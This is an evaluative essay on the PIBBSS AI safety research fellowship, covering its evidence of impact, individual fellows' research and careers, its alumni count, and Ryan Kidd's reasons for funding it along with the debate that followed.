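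In the comments on her post, someone who has worked with ML4Good, another AI safety training programme, objected that the top three participants in a cohort often matter more than all the others combined, and a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Another commenter made a similar point, and Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach AI safety without help. This reply is less convincing for PIBBSS than for most programmes, because an outstanding physicist or neuroscientist has good prospects in their own field and may never look for another way into AI safety. Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued that such programmes also aim to get people into the field sooner. A study with a comparison group could measure this by recording how long each person took to find a first job in AI safety.

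An extra researcher in AI safety also adds less to the field if someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, so many junior posts probably have several qualified candidates. PIBBSS could reply that its alumni know things that other candidates don't. To test that, someone would have to ask the alumni's employers who else was on the shortlist.

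## Individual cases and an outside funder's judgement

Outsiders cannot check an organizer's estimate of how many fellows made progress, but they can read a paper. After the first summer, they had almost nothing to read except one team's posts. In its reply to the reader who had asked about the missing links, PIBBSS added that it had let each fellow and mentor decide the form and content of their project's output. Academic supervision often works this way, but this arrangement meant PIBBSS couldn't promise outsiders anything to evaluate.

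Some of the 2022 work appeared later. In its 2024 funding application on Manifund, PIBBSS listed a paper by Sandbrink and colleagues on how artificial agents might motivate themselves to keep learning. The paper began as a project in the first fellowship and came out at a cognitive science conference two years later. Nešić later reported that one fellow's planned workshop on AI risk at an artificial life conference also went ahead. So part of the problem in 2022 was timing, although one paper and a workshop don't account for 18 projects.

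The 2023 list is more useful, because Nešić described every fellow's work, including projects with mixed results. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm with a set of desirable properties and found one with many of them, but it lacked some important ones. Guillaume Corlouer simulated the training of very simple models to test a mathematical theory of how models generalize. The theory's predictions matched some of the simulations and seemed to conflict with others. Only one fellow, who studied how to tell honest communication by an AI system from manipulation, submitted no written work.

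PIBBSS linked to recorded talks by 11 of its 12 fellows from 2024, but to posts or papers by only four. The fellow without a talk was Shaun Raviv, a journalist who spent the summer studying AI safety to write about it. PIBBSS published the list about three months after the fellowship, so some papers were probably not out yet.

These lists show that most fellows produced something, but there is less evidence that other researchers used it. Magdalena Wache, a 2024 fellow, worked on factored space models, a mathematical framework for reasoning about cause and effect at different levels of detail. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, an account of another AI safety programme, mentions a new paper on these models among the texts that participants read together. This was probably the paper Wache worked on, in which case her project reached at least one group of alignment researchers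 fairly quickly.

### Four fellows' research and careers

Gabriel Weil was already an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 cohort. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making AI developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Under strict liability, a developer would owe compensation for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The extra charge would give developers a reason to prevent the catastrophe. This works only if the smaller accidents happen first and reach a court.

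Weil wrote on the homepage of Principles of Intelligence that the programme "gave me my start in AI safety" and gave him the time and support to develop his own ideas on governance. He is well placed to judge that, though he has also sat on the organization's board since 2024. In February 2026 he was still a law professor, at Touro University, and was also a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. A survey that counted only new full-time jobs would miss him, even though his research changed direction.

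Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 cohort from biomedical research. He studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a language model's internal activity into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. Clarke found that these features do not occur independently, though it is convenient to treat them as if they did. Most combinations are rare, but a few are very common. A researcher who labels features one at a time may therefore miss any meanings that depend on a group of them.

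Clarke's post on this work, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, appeared on LessWrong at about the same time as the report on his cohort. The mentor who placed a fellow's paper at the 70th percentile of the field may have meant this project, but PIBBSS didn't name the fellow. Only three months after the fellowship, the organizers also wrote that Clarke's move into AI safety had "high counterfactual value", but they gave no evidence that he would otherwise have stayed in biomedicine. The homepage lists other fellows' jobs but doesn't mention him. His case is therefore better evidence about the fellowship's research than about its effect on careers.

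Agustín Martínez Suñé, from the same cohort, had done a PhD in computer science. He worked on agents built from language models, which can carry out long tasks but are not guaranteed to avoid forbidden actions. His framework combines the language model with automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal under explicit rules. His aim is a measurable safety guarantee, though any such guarantee depends on how accurately the rules describe the agent's situation.

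In December 2024, PIBBSS reported that Martínez Suñé had received an informal offer of a postdoc at a top university as a direct result of the fellowship. He had also begun setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. By February 2026 he was a postdoc at Oxford, and he wrote for the homepage that the fellowship had "played a key role" in his move into AI safety. His is the best documented of the four career changes, because the later job confirms the earlier report and he gives the same explanation as the organizers.

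Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist, was a researcher at Anthropic in February 2026. In his statement on the homepage, he credits the programme with providing the environment he needed to move into alignment, but he does not describe a particular result. He was probably in the first cohort, because the Manifund application quotes him as a mentor assessing the work of Nischal Mainali, a 2023 fellow. If so, PIBBSS turned a newcomer into a mentor within about a year, which is valuable when mentors are scarce, but some of the praise for later fellows came from people who owed their own start to the programme.

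Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher, says in his statement that he was a fellow in 2022. He is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and writes that the relationships he formed that summer still influence how he thinks about his work. Many other fellows who stayed in academia may well have been influenced in the same way, but such influence is very hard to measure.

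The organizers chose to publicize all of these people, so their success is weak evidence about the typical fellow. This matters less for a programme that hopes for a few exceptional recruits. A more serious problem is that the cases unevenly support the idea that AI safety needs *knowledge* from other fields. Weil used legal concepts that few machine-learning researchers would have known how to apply. But PIBBSS praised Clarke for his scientific rigour, and nothing in its description of his result comes from biomedicine. Martínez Suñé was already a computer scientist. Mainali may be a better example than Clarke or Martínez Suñé, since he applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models, and Kirchner considered the findings important for interpretability.

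### The figure of 73 alumni

In February 2026, the homepage of Principles of Intelligence advertised "73 alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". PIBBSS's mid-2026 call for the Cape Town cohort raised the figure to "over 73" and added independent research to the destinations.

The four cohorts up to 2025 account for only 67 of the 73 alumni given on the homepage. The London fellows of 2026 cannot be the other six, because the homepage already gave that total months before they started. PIBBSS had six research affiliates in 2024, which would fill the gap exactly, but this may be a coincidence. At least one affiliate, Corlouer, had already been a fellow, so adding the two groups would count him twice. The homepage also describes a six-week residency in applied mathematics, whose participants the organization might consider alumni.

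Whatever the explanation, 73 is at least as large as the number of people known to have completed the fellowship by then. If it covers everyone, every fellow found a place in government, a safety lab or a university. Most fellows came from universities, so a biologist who returned to the same laboratory and did no further work on AI would still count. Weil and Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician in the 2024 cohort, were already professors when they joined.

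The number is therefore best read as a rough count of alumni. A placement rate would be the share of fellows working on AI safety at a fixed time after the programme. PIBBSS has named several employers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but has not published how many alumni work at each or how many have left the field.

### Ryan Kidd's reasons for a $25,000 grant

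The most detailed outside assessment of PIBBSS is *Why I funded PIBBSS*, in which Ryan Kidd explains his decision to give it $25,000 in September 2024. Kidd is chief executive and co-founder of MATS, and also distributes money to other projects through Manifund. His grant was the minimum the project would accept. PIBBSS was asking for $3 million, or $1.2 million for a bare-bones version, and by its own estimate $25,000 would not quite have paid for one fellow. The grant is still the second-largest donation on Kidd's public record.

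Kidd thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research that had a low chance of success but might prove critical if the more popular approaches failed. He said this could happen if AI systems cannot take over alignment research in the way some people hope, or if their abilities increase very suddenly. He considered the mix of projects at MATS, about half basic and half applied, a better strategy for the field as a whole. But MATS and the AI companies were already doing that work, so he saw more value in adding something they neglected.

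Kidd also wanted more people who can connect exploratory theory with experiments. MATS calls them "Connectors" and has found that they are rare, take years to develop and have few job openings, although some start new research areas. He thought training one would ideally take 12 to 24 months, and that the ten weeks at MATS were far too short. The PIBBSS fellowship lasts only about two weeks longer, so his argument is much stronger for the affiliate programme, which supports people for at least six months.

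Finally, he thought PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. His three highlights were Weil's work on liability, Soto's on decision theory and Adam Shai's on interpretability. Weil and Soto were fellows in 2023, but Shai was an affiliate.

Shai had spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. With PIBBSS's support, he applied computational mechanics to language models. This theory describes what a system must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would constantly update the probability it assigned to each state. The researchers calculated the geometric pattern these probabilities form and found the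 same pattern in the network's internal activity. Shai later founded a research organization, Simplex, and supervised scholars at MATS.

This is probably the most influential work associated with PIBBSS, but Ammann told Kidd that Shai's ideas were already relatively mature when PIBBSS took them on. She called the support a good example of helping an early idea become a research programme that can attract other backing. The case shows what longer support can do for an experienced scientist with a promising idea, which is different from introducing a newcomer to alignment over a summer.

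### Kidd's reservations and the replies

Kidd worried most that PIBBSS might be giving up unusual research for mainstream interpretability. That could make it easier to raise money, but he thought it would be a mistake, because the field needed a reputable home for "weird ideas". He also had not examined the selection process he urged PIBBSS to publish. He thought his donation made little difference to an organization with such a large budget. He said he might give much more if PIBBSS failed to raise enough elsewhere, but his record includes no second grant.

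Kidd is independent of PIBBSS and knows better than most people how hard it is to run such a programme. However, he wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather rely on experts, including PIBBSS. His assessment is useful on strategy and the organizers' competence, but it adds little to the evidence on research quality.

Ammann's reply reveals more about the first two years than anything in the retrospectives. She wrote that she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs" from that period. In February 2024, Nešić had written for them both that they were "considerably more excited" about the 2023 research than about the previous year's. Both statements can be true, since research can improve a lot and still disappoint, but the official report included only the more positive one.

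She attributed the problem to theory that was never tested against anything real. Several theoretical projects had seemed compelling but led nowhere, because nothing forced the researchers to turn abstract ideas into testable predictions. PIBBSS therefore wanted ambitious theory that researchers could check repeatedly against real systems. She still saw value in projects without such a test, but thought finding one was an important way to make progress. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* offers some outside support for this view, stating that most PIBBSS projects that lead to papers have an experiment at their core.

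Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher and recent mentor, defended a moderate amount of mainstream work. He suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of fellows should do empirical research, about half of them in interpretability. He thought this would not duplicate MATS, because PIBBSS accepts people with unusual backgrounds whom a more selective programme might reject, and because interpretability needs new perspectives as much as any other area. He had also seen at a PIBBSS retreat how much theorists and experimenters learned from each other.

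His range is close to the 10 to 15 per cent that Ammann preferred, but the 2024 cohort may already have exceeded both. At least three of the 12 fellows (25 per cent), including Clarke, ran experiments on language models, and Ammann would start to worry at 20 per cent. The share is lower if the limit applies only to people who arrive with a background in machine learning, which Clarke lacked. Nobody in the discussion said whether the limit referred to fellows' research or their backgrounds, and the drift Kidd feared may or may not have already happened, depending largely on which they meant.

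Lucas Teixeira, the new research director, denied that PIBBSS was breaking with its founding aim and said it still focused mainly on new concepts, free from pressure for quick applications. Teixeira favoured testing ideas early on current AI systems, which Teixeira saw as stand-ins, like brains and ant colonies, for the more powerful systems that worry researchers. But Teixeira said the fellowship existed to serve the whole field and should also host work that did not suit the research director's taste. Teixeira later added that the affiliate programme followed the staff's preferences more closely than the fellowship, where mentors have the final say. If so, a change in leadership should affect the affiliates first.

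Other evidence also counts against a simple move to the mainstream. In the Manifund application that Kidd funded, PIBBSS criticized interpretability researchers for relying on plausible labels for features and doing too little to rule out chance patterns. An organization can host interpretability work and still disagree with how most people do it. Clarke's finding about features that occur together fits this criticism well.

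Clem von Stengel shared Kidd's wish for more openness about admissions but did not want all the feedback to come from the AI safety community. Von Stengel thought academics who study basic questions about minds and learning, often for reasons other than AI safety, should have a say too. PIBBSS has since become somewhat more open. Its 2026 call sets out the application stages, but not how the organizers score applicants or choose between research topics.

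### Would AI companies use the research?

James Lucassen raised a more basic doubt in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Alignment is much easier if AI improves gradually, because people can correct mistakes along the way, and all the prominent approaches depend on this. Lucassen expected companies to use these easier methods even if agent foundations researchers worked out how to align systems that improve very quickly. The easier methods would probably be enough if progress was gradual, but if it was sudden, everyone would die and the better theory would go unused.

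He saw two ways this could be wrong. Researchers might find convincing enough evidence of a sudden jump to make companies pause or change their plans, or invent a method so good that companies would prefer it even if progress were gradual. He thought both unlikely, but added that a low probability of success did not make the work worthless.

Kidd replied that the speed of improvement mattered less to his decision than how long it would take to develop general AI and whether AI abilities would suddenly outpace safety training. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. AI progress might stall, leaving time to design reliable agents from first principles. Or people might build AI systems good enough to do alignment research, stop work on anything more powerful, and use those systems for that research. Human overseers would then need existing theory to judge the systems'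 answers.

AI progress has not stalled since 2024, so Kidd's argument now depends mostly on the second situation. That situation requires governments or companies to agree to a halt, which is close to the change of plans that Lucassen considered unlikely. His objection applies most directly to theoretical projects such as Soto's. It applies less to Clarke's, because people already use sparse autoencoders to study existing models, and less still to Weil's, because courts and legislatures can impose liability on unwilling companies.
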